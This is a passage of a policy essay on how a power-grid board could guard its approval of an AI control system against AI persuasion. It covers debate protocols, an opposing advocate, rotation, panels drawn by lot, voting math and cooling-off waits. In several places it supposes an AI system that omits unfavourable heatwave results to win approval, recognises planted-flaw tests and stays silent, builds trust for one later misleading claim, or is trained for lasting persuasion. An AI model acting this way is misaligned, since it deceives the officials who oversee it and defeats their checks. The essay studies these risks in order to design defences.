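*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the job of finding a mistake from the opponent to the proposer. The proposer breaks its claim into parts, and the opponent gives each part a probability of being true. The proposer then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find a mistake, the opponent wins, so the proposer no longer benefits from obfuscation.

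The tradeoff is that correct arguments also lose if they depend on many uncertain parts all being exactly right. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in the main result, which new co-authors found and fixed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. In its example, the two sides agree to accept a claim if most published papers support it. If the proposer lists two-thirds of the papers as support but no more than half actually support the claim, at least a sixth of all papers are wrongly listed, which is at least a quarter of the proposer's list. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding an error, and ten such checks raise the chance to at least 94%.

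If the proposer says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues propose a rule under which the opponent only has to show that the argument is this fragile for the proposer to lose.

The saving grows when each part has parts of its own. Splitting into 99 parts at each of three levels produces 970,299 small claims at the bottom. If the argument is as sturdy as the two-thirds example at every level, a random path down has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of finding an error. About 190 such paths give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

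A safety case often has the fragile form because it claims that every component works. If a grid stays up only when all ten protective devices work, and one is faulty, an opponent who can test five has a 50% chance of finding it. If the developer designs the grid to survive two failures, the safety claim is false only when at least three devices are faulty, and five tests then have a 92% chance of finding one. Backup devices therefore make the grid safer and the claim about it easier to challenge.

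These results assume idealised debaters and a judge who answers small questions correctly. They don't tell the board how to divide a real safety analysis into parts. But the board can adopt the main idea by announcing beforehand that it will refuse any argument that neither side can test, even if nobody finds a mistake in it. This rule would sometimes lead the board to refuse a safe system, and the region would continue to have blackouts. With a threshold just under 5%, refusing is still usually the right choice, and it gives developers a good reason to write arguments that can be tested.

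### Who should argue against the developer

The board could let anyone oppose the application, but it needs at least one opponent it can count on, and each candidate for that role has a different weakness.

| Opponent | Reason to find flaws | What the opponent may miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Rival supplier of AI controls | Wants the contract | Faults that its own product shares |
| Supplier of the old controls | Wants to keep its customers | Failures of the old controls |
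| Member of the board's staff | Has been told to | Anything that would upset colleagues |
| Independent public advocate | Reputation and professional duty | Good points in the application |

Many US states pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies that want to raise prices. A similar office for AI applications would not have the interests that the two suppliers share. To avoid repeating Team B, the board could let the advocate support an application after investigating it, and judge the office by whether later tests confirm its objections. Losing money or standing for false alarms would give the advocate a reason to be selective.

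The advocate would need AI to keep up with an analysis that another AI system wrote in under two weeks. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that researches and writes both sides of an American school debate. It won 9 of 10 simulated rounds when it opposed a human-written case and 8 of 10 when it proposed its own. Five debate coaches rated the quality of its arguments at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for human ones. An AI system scored the rounds and the sample was small, so "superpersuasive" is an overstatement, but writing a competent opposing brief is no longer expensive. The system's success on both sides also suggests that skill mattered more than which side was right.

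If the advocate uses the same model as the developer, the two briefs will be about equally skilled, which is why many debate experiments use one model for both sides. But the briefs will also tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the model finds 60% of serious flaws, and the results of two copies are bound to match half the time and are independent otherwise. When the developer's copy has missed a flaw, the advocate's copy will find it only 30% of the time (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6). A weaker model that finds 45% of flaws, independently of the developer's model, would be a better choice.

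This calculation is about honest mistakes. If the developer's staff removed the heatwave results, a copy of the same model might find them as easily as any other model, if it had the full logs. If the AI system itself left them out to win approval, a copy might leave them out again. The members would then read two briefs that differed only on minor points, and would probably find the agreement reassuring. The board should therefore never accept the developer's own system as the only critic, and it should choose the advocate's models by the same rules as its own AI checkers.

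The two sides should also have to agree on what they disagree about. English courts can already direct opposing expert witnesses to write a joint statement of this kind. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, on the grounds that a contest in persuasion is too hard for a weak judge to assess. The two sides would narrow their dispute to a few points that the judge can check. For the grid board, the result might be a one-page statement that the developer and the advocate agree on the winter results but disagree about whether demand in a heatwave could rise by more than 15%. The board's engineers could then spend their time on that question. The board would still need the full briefs, because the page would omit any issue that both sides had overlooked.

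### When one side is much stronger

Suppose the application has a serious hidden flaw. If the opponent finds it with probability *f*, and the members understand it and act on it with probability *a* once they are shown it, the procedure works with probability *fa*. If a weak opponent finds 20% of flaws and the members act on 80% of those, the procedure works 16% of the time. Training the members to act on every valid objection raises this only to 20%, whereas an opponent who finds 60% of flaws raises it to 48% with the original members.

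Officials' skill still matters, since the judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues benefited only when they checked the critic's claims. But an official needs much less skill to check a specific claim than to find a flaw in twelve chapters. If an opponent can reduce its objection to one missing log file, she can judge it even when both briefs come from systems far more capable than she is. Adversarial briefing could therefore still work if AI systems became much more persuasive, as long as both sides had such systems.

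A developer with the best model may be the only one that has it. If the advocate has to rely on last year's public models, *f* could fall towards zero while the two briefs still look evenly matched. A member might then trust the application more than she would have without an opponent. The opposite imbalance is also dangerous, as Team B showed, because a brilliant opponent could persuade the board to refuse a safe system.

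The board can narrow the gap by giving the advocate at least as much computing power and time as the developer spent on the analysis. It could also give the advocate facts that the developer's AI system doesn't have, such as readings from independent meters. If no other model is good enough, the board can require a copy of the developer's model for the advocate and test it on old applications with planted flaws. Finding those flaws would show that the copy can criticise an application, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise the test and still not mention the heatwaves.

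## Rotating and randomly assigning the officials who decide

Even with a strong opponent in place, the grid board's five members might deal with the same developer for years, over upgrades, faults and new applications. When the same people keep meeting, an official comes to trust the other side and may feel she owes it a favour, while the persuader learns how she thinks. Rotating officials interrupts this process.

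Governments use rotation mainly against corruption, and the clearest experimental evidence is about bribes.

### Bribes between strangers

In 1998, the German government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in sensitive areas. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a "firm" could send an "official" up to nine talers, which the players exchanged for cash at the end. If she accepted, she received three times the amount. She then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt option also took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

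The official didn't have to return the favour, and doing so cost her six talers, so a firm had reason to bribe her only if it trusted her. In an earlier version of the game, each of 18 firms played with the same official throughout. In Abbink's version, 27 firms met a randomly chosen official each round and couldn't tell who she was. The average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials chose the corrupt option in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Even when a firm had offered them a bribe, officials were less likely to return the favour.

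Each firm met the same three officials repeatedly, but the players didn't know this. The uncertainty seems to have been enough to discourage bribery. Real firms usually know the new official's name, so rotation in a government office may have a weaker effect.

Later experiments had broadly similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren 2020), players in both countries returned favours to strangers less often than to regular partners. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020) tested rotation with officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions.

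These results apply only partly to manipulation, because a misleading argument can work without the official returning a favor. A board member who would never take a gift may still stop checking an AI system that has been right for two years. Rotation would break that habit, but the bribery games don't show how much this would help. Abbink also points out that bribery can happen without a lasting relationship. Cities have bribed their way to hosting the Olympic Games, even though they may never deal with the voting committee members again.

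### Auditors and bank examiners

Company auditors work more like the grid board, because they judge documents their clients have written about themselves. Several countries require the partner who leads an audit to hand over to a colleague after a fixed period, which is five years in the United States.

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audit adjustments in China, which are corrections that auditors make to a client's draft accounts. They found that audits were better in the years just before and after a compulsory change of partner. A new partner brings a fresh view, and a departing partner has good reason to be careful because her successor will see her work.

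*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that financial reports were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two, especially at larger clients. At accounting firms outside the four largest, the difficulties lasted at least three years.

A third result is that rotation makes little difference. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, examined US companies from 2008 to 2014 and found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little benefit from a fresh look. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to their published accounts in the first two years after a change of partner (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). New partners may be finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would count in favour of rotation.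 Their audits also took more hours, although clients paid lower fees.

These studies cover different countries and measure quality in different ways, so they may all be right. I think rotation improves this kind of judgement modestly at most, and a newcomer's inexperience can cancel the improvement for two or three years. The grid board could limit the effect of inexperience by replacing one member each year. With five-year terms, only two members at a time would then be in their first two years.

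Accounting firms also ease the handover by "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the work before taking over. This preserves knowledge about the client, but the newcomer may also adopt her predecessor's opinion of it. Bringing the old partner back can also introduce bias. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory break tended to treat it more favourably.

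Bank supervisors rotate for the same reason. In 2024, GAO criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for not requiring case managers for large banks to rotate after a few years, as other US bank regulators did. GAO warned that managers who stay "risk developing close relationships with institution management", according to Banking Dive. GAO was still asking for the change in 2026.

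A bank's rating depends partly on who examines it. State and federal regulators take turns supervising some US banks on a fixed schedule, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) found that federal regulators downgraded banks about twice as often as state regulators did. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that an examiner's identity helped predict a bank's rating even when the bank's condition was the same. A bank could therefore gain an advantage by choosing its examiner or preparing for a particular one. Random assignment removes that advantage, but it also makes each bank's rating partly a matter of luck.

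Random assignment can also show whether AI is influencing officials who decide thousands of similar cases. If the Home Office assigned asylum cases to caseworkers at random and let only half of the caseworkers see AI summaries, a difference in approval rates too large to be explained by chance would show that the summaries were changing decisions. This would be much better evidence than asking caseworkers whether a summary had influenced them. The grid board decides too few cases for this test.

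### What the AI system remembers

When a human lobbyist's contact leaves, both sides have to start again. An AI system can keep a record of every official it has dealt with. Suppose the grid board replaces one member a year. After ten years, the developer's system will have dealt with 15 members, none of whom served for more than five years. It may have a better record than anyone on the board of why an earlier panel dropped a question about transformer cooling, and a new member might ask it.

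Rotation changes which officials decide, but the AI system can still remember individuals unless the board also restricts its memory of them. Contact rules can require that any copy the board runs has its memory wiped, but they can't stop the developer from keeping its own notes or giving a fresh copy the board's published votes, decisions and transcripts. The transcripts let a rival supplier reply to the developer, and they also show the developer what worries each member. The board could reveal less by sending all written questions in its own name, so that nobody outside can tell which member asked.

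Deleting all personal records would still leave the system with general lessons about officials. After talking with 500 regulators, it might have learned that former engineers respond to test data and former politicians to stories about blackouts, and it could apply this to an official it had never met.

It is unclear how much the personal records help a persuader. Short profiles added less than a point of persuasion in the experiments described earlier, so a persuader might lose little when an official leaves. Records of years of conversations could help far more, and rotation does the most good if they do.

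Rotation also brings in a newcomer who hasn't seen the system give hundreds of right answers, so she has more reason to check its claims. This protects the board if the system has been answering accurately so that one misleading claim will be believed in an important decision. If the system is honest, the extra checking takes time and the board learns little that the last member didn't already know. The newcomer may not check for long, because her colleagues will tell her that the system is reliable and its past forecasts will be in the file.

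She also knows less about power grids than the member she replaced, which probably makes her somewhat easier to persuade, judging by the experimental evidence. People who rely on relationships lose the most influence when members rotate. A retired engineer who has warned the board about hot weather for a decade has to earn a new member's trust from scratch. But if the developer's system persuades by supplying large amounts of information, it can be almost fully effective from the start.

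In the experiments on AI persuasion, the persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers, as they would be under perfect rotation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI still won over nearly half of initial opponents in a single chat. Some participants came back for further chats on other issues, but AI's advantage over humans also held in their first session. Officials should be harder to persuade than these volunteers. But if a persuader can win over an official in one conversation, replacing that official every year, or even every week, won't protect the board.

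### Drawing the panel by lot

Scheduled rotation lets everyone see who comes next. If a board announces in January who will join in September, a persuader has eight months to influence her. A random draw just before the hearing avoids this. In the fourth century BC, Athenian courts assigned jurors by lot on the morning of the trial so that nobody knew in advance whom to bribe.

Suppose the grid board keeps a pool of 40 qualified people and draws five of them on the day of the hearing, and that the developer wins over each person with probability 0.3 at a first meeting but 0.6 after a year of friendly contact. These numbers are invented. If the developer knows the five members a year ahead and works on all of them, it has a 68% chance of winning at least three votes. If it has time to work on only five of the 40, the chance falls to 22%. If it works on none, the chance is 16%.

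This works well against a human lobbyist, who can court only a limited number of people. An AI system can hold friendly conversations with all 40 people in the pool at once, which brings its chance back up to 68%. Random selection hides which five people will decide, so it protects the board only if reaching the whole pool is expensive or forbidden. Contact rules would have to cover all 40, most of whom have other jobs and may use AI at work every day.

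There may also be too few qualified people for a pool that large. Few people understand both AI controllers and power grids, and many of those who do will have worked for the developer or its rivals. A board could fill the remaining places with capable people from related fields, but they would depend more on the twelve chapters.

### How a majority vote changes the odds

A panel can make manipulation harder or easier than it would be with one official. If the persuader wins over each of five members independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting at least three is

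*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 0.3, this gives 0.16, so the panel cuts the persuader's chance almost in half. At *p* = 0.7, it gives 0.84, so the persuader does better against the panel than against one person. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same pattern in 1785 for voters trying to find the right answer. Larger panels strengthen the effect in both directions.

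| Chance of winning one official | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The AI in the persuasion experiments was just below the 50% tipping point, so a panel would give almost no protection against it. A slightly more persuasive AI would do better against a panel than against a single official, and better still against a larger panel.

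Requiring four votes out of five for approval moves the tipping point. A persuader with *p* = 0.3 would then get approval only 3% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.7 would get it 53% of the time instead of 84%. But a rival supplier that wants a refusal would now need to persuade only two members. With *p* = 0.3, its chance of success would rise from 16% to 47%. A board that fears a wrongful approval far more than a wrongful refusal might accept this, provided it takes into account that refusals also cause blackouts.

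All these figures assume that the members make their mistakes independently, but the grid board's members probably don't, because they all read the same twelve chapters. Suppose that one time in three the developer's system finds a very convincing selection of facts. It then wins over each member with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.05. Its average chance with any one member is still 0.3. But a convincing selection is likely to win over several members at once, so the developer gets its majority 31% of the time, about twice as often as with independent members, and the panel protects no better than one official would.

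Discussion among members has a similar effect, helping the side that would otherwise lose more often, even if members are equally good at convincing one another. Take independent members with *p* = 0.3 again. Suppose that when exactly two favour approval, they persuade a third member half the time, and when exactly three do, the other two persuade one of them to switch half the time. The developer's chance rises from 16% to 25%, because panels with two supporters are more common than panels with three. If *p* is 0.7, the same discussions lower its chance from 84% to 75%.

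Members also share knowledge when they talk, and a member who has noticed that the heatwave results are missing should tell the others. If members cast provisional votes on paper before the discussion, they keep some of their independence and she can still speak up. The board could also choose two members by lot to study the raw test results and the opposing brief before they read the developer's chapters. Those two would start with different impressions from the rest, but they would still miss anything absent from every document.

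The board can estimate roughly whether *p* is above or below one half. It could give all 40 people in the pool an old application with a serious hidden flaw, let an AI system argue for approval, and count how many vote yes. If 12 do, *p* is about 0.3, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and a panel should help. If 28 do, a larger panel would make things worse, and the board should focus on what the members read and whom they talk to. However, the test can use only AI systems that the board can obtain. A developer with a far more capable system might win over most of the pool at the first meeting, while the board still believed *p* was safely below one half.

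## Cooling-off periods before a binding decision

Even if an AI system can win over most officials at a first meeting, a board can impose a cooling-off period so that nobody votes while the meeting is fresh in their minds. In government, the term more often refers to a rule that bars former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a set time, such as the two years that US senators must wait before lobbying Congress. That rule limits former officials' ability to sell their inside connections, but it doesn't delay decisions.

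Waiting before a decision can let the effect of a persuasive conversation fade. It can also get the official away from pressure, such as a hall full of angry residents, and give her staff time to finish other checks. One night may be enough to relieve the pressure, but the effect of the conversation takes months to fade. The five checks on the safety analysis would take a board with ten engineers about 21 weeks, more than twice as long as the comment period.

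### How long AI persuasion lasts

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions right after the conversation, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* recommends longer studies to find out whether the effects last. A few researchers have followed up with participants, including Hackenburg and colleagues, who found in their 2025 experiments that 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month.

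In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

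In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back in September 2026 to 2,782 participants from the comparison of AI with expert persuaders and asked for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The team also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and detected no remaining effect on donations. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, and the 1.9-point estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

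Other effects have faded much less. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment in which talking to an AI increased intellectual humility, and the whole gain remained after 14 days.

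*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots that favoured judging actions either by moral rules or by their consequences. Two weeks later, participants' shift towards rules had partly faded, but the shift towards consequences had not faded significantly. Each group had only about 60 people. A lasting shift of this kind could affect the grid board, because each member's threshold for approval depends on how much worse they think a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal.

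It's unclear why some effects last so much longer than others. People who believe a conspiracy theory may think about it often and remember a good argument against it, whereas survey participants have little reason to think again about a policy a researcher picked for them. A board member works on the grid application every week and has the twelve chapters on her desk, so a shift in her opinion will probably last longer than a shift in a survey participant's.

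### A shift that outlasts the wait

Suppose again that members vote yes above 50 on a 100-point scale. A conversation with the developer's system raises a member's support by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain after a month. A member who started at 47 would have voted no without the conversation. She is at 57 just after it and at 51 a month later, so she still votes yes.

The table shows the same calculation for other members. The last column assumes that 14% of the shift remains after ten months, as in the expert comparison.

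| Support before the chat | Straight after | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 52 (yes) | 46 (no) | 43.4 (no) |
| 45 | 55 (yes) | 49 (no) | 46.4 (no) |
| 47 | 57 (yes) | 51 (yes) | 48.4 (no) |
| 49 | 59 (yes) | 53 (yes) | 50.4 (yes) |

A one-month wait changes the votes only of members who started between 4 and 10 points short of approval. Members who started less than 4 points short are the easiest for the developer to win over, and they still vote for approval after the wait.

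A half-life is an unreliable way for the board to calculate how long to wait, because it assumes the effect shrinks by the same fraction every month, and no single half-life fits both the one-month and ten-month results. If 40% of the effect remains after one month, the half-life is about 23 days, and 6% should remain after three months and 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) after ten. The AI's 12.9-point effect should then have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but it was still 1.9 points. A half-life of about three and a half months would fit the ten-month result, but then 82% of the effect should remain after one month, about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025.

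The two experiments used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough. A fast drop followed by slow fading, or none, seems to fit better:

*E*(*t*) = *F* + (*S* − *F*)*e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *S* is the shift straight after the conversation, *F* is the part that lasts, and *τ* determines how quickly the rest fades. If *F* is two points, a member who started one point short of switching sides will still switch, however long the wait. The existing follow-ups can't show whether the effect levels off or keeps fading more and more slowly.

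### Pressure and anger

The evidence that waiting relieves pressure comes from studies of interactions between people. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest. When advisers disclosed the conflict, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they knew what the adviser wanted and felt obliged to help. The pressure was weaker when people could change their minds later or decide in private. A board member who votes in front of the developer's engineers as soon as they finish speaking cannot decide in private or change her mind later.

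The setting also affects whether people take in what they read. The Institute for the Fiduciary Standard's *How Mere Presence and Mandatory Waiting Periods Affect Consumer Decisions with Disclosures* (2018) summarises an experiment in which people who had just finished a paid study received a disclosure form. One paragraph invited them to initial the form if they wanted to hear about future studies that paid almost twice as much. Of those who received the form alone and had to wait at their desks, 35.2% initialled it, compared with 4.8% of those who received it at the payment window. The first group was both alone and made to wait, so this comparison can't show how much the wait contributed.

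A wait does not always make people more cautious. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, tested a 24-hour wait in a game where one player proposes how to split a prize and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The wait made people less likely to reject unfair offers when the prize was tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but it made no difference when the prize was cash. Accepting was the profitable choice, so the wait probably helped the players receiving offers, but it also gave the proposers what they wanted. Similarly, a board member angry about a misleading answer might calm down during a wait and approve the system.

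People who make rules seem to expect a waiting period to reduce risk-taking. In Grossmann's *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), members of the American public set limits on someone else's gamble. They expected the average gambler to take less risk after a day's thought, but set the same limit with or without the delay.

The best evidence that waiting periods change serious decisions comes from gun sales. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used changes in US state laws since 1970 to estimate that making handgun buyers wait reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Some of those killings would have been impulsive. A vote on a power grid after months of evidence is much less impulsive, so there is less for a waiting period to correct.

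### What happens if nobody acts

Grossmann distinguishes waits before a choice from consumer laws that let people undo a purchase afterwards. Some places require waits for gun purchases, sterilisation, marriage and divorce. Under the consumer laws, American buyers can cancel many doorstep purchases within three business days, and European buyers have 14 days for most online orders. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, calls the American rules "illusory consumer protection" because few buyers cancel. Many buyers may be happy with what they bought, but a buyer with doubts must admit a mistake and contact the seller, or the sale stands.

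Under some constitutions, an amendment lapses unless parliament approves it a second time after a delay. Sweden's parliament, for example, has to pass an amendment twice, in identical wording, with a general election in between. The election lets voters replace members who supported the amendment, so a persuader would have to win over some new members and keep the support of those who return. It is hard to tell how many bad amendments this rule has stopped, because governments tend not to propose amendments they expect to lose.

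The grid board should copy the constitutional default and let approval lapse without a second vote, so that the developer has to win a majority again after the wait. If approval at the hearing stood unless members cancelled it within a month, a member with doubts would have to reopen a decision that her colleagues regarded as settled.

### Contact during the wait

In the example, 4 of the 10 points remain after a month. If the developer's system talks to the member again the evening before the vote, the system might add another 10. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research.

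Slow, covert persuasion seems to shift opinion much less than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week chatbot experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

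This result is evidence against the fear that an AI adviser could gradually win over an official without her noticing. But eight weeks is much shorter than the two years an adviser might spend earning her trust. The policy also may not have come up often in everyday chats, whereas a board member who uses an AI assistant at work will probably raise the grid application herself. Kalla also argues that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is less reassuring for officials because they have to hear what applicants say.

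Even an honest assistant might weaken a member's judgement during the wait. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), over four weeks, people judged the truth of information before, during and after getting help from a chatbot. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistakes, and its influence may have grown over time. But when they then judged new items without it, their accuracy fell from week to week.

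The grid board should therefore stop all contact between its members and the applicant's system during the wait, and count the wait from the last conversation instead of from the hearing. If it can block contact for only part of the wait, it should choose the final weeks, because a conversation has its strongest effect right afterwards. Messages that staff intercept shouldn't restart the wait, or a rival supplier could delay the vote indefinitely by sending one every week.

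### Evidence that stays convincing

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%. They had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections. The AI's lead still shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, so a wait may still help a board that has heard a persuasive AI on one side and a person on the other.

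The influence of good arguments also fades. A retired engineer's warning about hot weather may sway a member at the hearing but have little effect on her two months later.

Waiting alone is especially ineffective against selective reporting. A member who trusts the grid system because of its winter storm results will have the same reason to trust it next month, unless someone finds the missing heatwave results before then. The board should therefore base the length of the wait on how long the checks will take, not on an estimate of how fast persuasion fades.

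### Real and manufactured urgency

A persuader can also press the board to skip the wait. The developer might say that its equipment supplier's price expires on Friday, or apply so late in the year that the wait runs into the first cold weeks. An AI system could add to the pressure with true statements about recent faults in the old controls and the chance of a cold winter. If the board accepts the deadline, its staff have less time to check whether it is real.

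The board can weaken this tactic by deciding how long the wait will be before it receives any applications, and by refusing to shorten it to meet an applicant's commercial deadlines. It should ask the grid's operators, not the developer, whether the old controls can last another month. The supplier of the old controls benefits from delay because each extra month brings more sales, so the board shouldn't let either company choose the length of the wait.

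Delay does real harm if the new system is safe. Suppose refusing a safe system would cause harm *R*, spread evenly over ten years, and approving an unsafe one would cause 20*R*. A one-month wait then costs *R*/120 if the system is safe. Let *s* be the chance that the wait leads the board to refuse an unsafe system it would otherwise have approved. If there is an 8% chance that the system is unsafe, and the wait never makes the board refuse a safe one, the wait is worthwhile when

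0.08 × *s* × 20*R* > 0.92 × *R*/120

which means *s* only has to exceed about 0.5%. In an emergency, the answer is different. If the old controls are failing and half of the harm from refusal would occur in the next month, *s* has to exceed about 29%. Few waits would achieve that without checks that are likely to find a flaw. A board therefore needs some way to act quickly in an emergency, although any exception gives a persuader a reason to invent one.

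### A wait with a fresh decision

In a simple cooling-off period, members hear the case in June and vote in July. They may still talk to the developer in between, and they may vote on an impression whose source they can't remember. In a stricter version, members stop all contact with the developer after the hearing, and staff add the results of their checks to the file. In July, members read the written record, give written reasons that cite it, and vote again.

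Reading the record would still persuade members. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 52% more, so the written messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If members spend July rereading the developer's twelve chapters, they may regain much of the confidence that had faded. They should start with the test results and the opposing brief.

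The board should also keep secret any provisional votes taken before the wait. In a 1955 experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people were less willing to revise a judgement they had committed to publicly. A member who had announced her support at the hearing might defend it in July even if she had lost confidence in it.

The stricter version also has drawbacks, since a transcript won't show that an engineer hesitated for ten seconds before answering a question about hot weather, and members may have forgotten the hesitation by July. No published experiment seems to have compared the two versions with an AI persuader, so the case for the stricter one depends on separate findings about contact, privacy and written text.

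### How well waits hold up

A waiting period should protect against pressure and mood even if AI becomes far more persuasive, as long as contact stops during the wait. A member who is exhausted after a nine-hour hearing will be rested a week later, no matter how capable the AI that wrote the application is.

A cooling-off period offers much less protection against a persuader built to change beliefs lastingly. In the 2025 experiments, the model that picked the most persuasive draft replies selected only for an immediate change of opinion. A developer could instead train a system on what people still believe a month later. Such a system might ask a board member to explain the case for approval in her own words, or give her facts she will come across again in her daily work.

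The board can use the AI systems it can obtain to test how much a wait would help. The 40 people in its pool can talk to the AI and then vote on the old application with a hidden flaw. A month later, the board can ask them to vote again, with no further contact with the AI and no new evidence. If 20 vote yes at first and only eight do a month later, the wait itself is useful. If 18 still vote yes, the board should wait only as long as its engineers need to finish their checks.

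## Using the safeguards together and deciding who may suspend them

The engineers' checks take longer than any other step, so the grid board has to build its timetable around them. All five checks on the safety analysis need 206 person-weeks, but 100 of those are for deciding whether the developer answered the right question. If the board writes the question before anyone applies, 106 remain. Two of the ten engineers will be busy questioning the AI system, and the other eight can finish the checks in a little over 13 weeks.

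| Week | Who acts | What they do | What goes on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Board | Sets the question, the required tests and the length of the wait | All three |
| 0 | Developer | Files the final software, the twelve chapters, the raw data and a signed list of every simulation | The chapters and the signed list |
| 1–9 | Residents and outside groups | Send comments and declare any payments from the applicant or its rivals | Comments and declarations |
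| 1–14 | Two contact engineers | Put written questions to the system | Full transcripts |
| 1–14 | Eight other engineers | Run the checks, using storms and heatwaves the board chose | Results |
| 1–12 | Public advocate | Investigates and writes the opposing case | The brief |
| 13–15 | Developer and advocate | Reply to each other and list what they disagree about | Replies and a one-page statement |
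| 16 | Five members | Learn on Monday that the lot has fallen on them, read until Thursday, hear both sides on Friday and cast secret provisional votes | Transcript of the hearing |
| 17–20 | All ten engineers | Test the disputed points while members have no contact with either side | Results |
| 21 | Five members | Vote again | Votes and written reasons |

This takes about 12 weeks longer than a sixty-day comment period followed immediately by a vote. By the calculation used for the one-month wait, the extra time is worthwhile if it raises the board's chance of catching an unsafe system by about 1.3 percentage points, provided it never makes the board refuse a safe system.

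The members see the case last, and they see the test results and the opposing brief before the developer's chapters. If those chapters are each as long as the 208-page one in the nuclear demonstration, they total about 2,500 pages. Nobody can read that much in four days, so members would have to read most of it during the wait.

### Safeguards that help each other and safeguards that conflict

The wait and the checks depend on each other. Much of a persuasive conversation's effect would remain after four weeks without contact, but in that time ten engineers can do 40 person-weeks of checking. The one-page statement lets them focus on two or three disputed points instead of spreading their time over twelve chapters.

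The opposing brief covers a gap in the engineers' checks, because the engineers work from the board's list while the advocate can look anywhere. The engineers in turn test the advocate's claims, which nobody did well enough for Team B. Either can compare the signed list of simulations with the logs.

Rotation conflicts with verification because an engineer who leaves takes her knowledge of the grid with her. The board can rotate its voting members and keep its engineers, but the developer's system will then have more information about the engineers than about the members. A compromise is to keep the engineers on staff and assign each one to a different applicant every two or three years.

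Restricting contact with the system can leave the opposing side too little time to question it. If the two contact engineers have ten hours a week with the system, they have 140 hours over 14 weeks to divide between the board's questions and the advocate's, while the developer has been able to question it day and night. The advocate should have its own contact staff and hours. The system might then persuade those staff to drop a good objection, but the advocate has no vote, and the board's engineers can read the transcript.

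Keeping the board's AI checkers secret stops developers from practising on them, but it conflicts with publishing everything. The board could publish the results and show the checkers' names only to an outside auditor.

### Winning an exemption instead of the case
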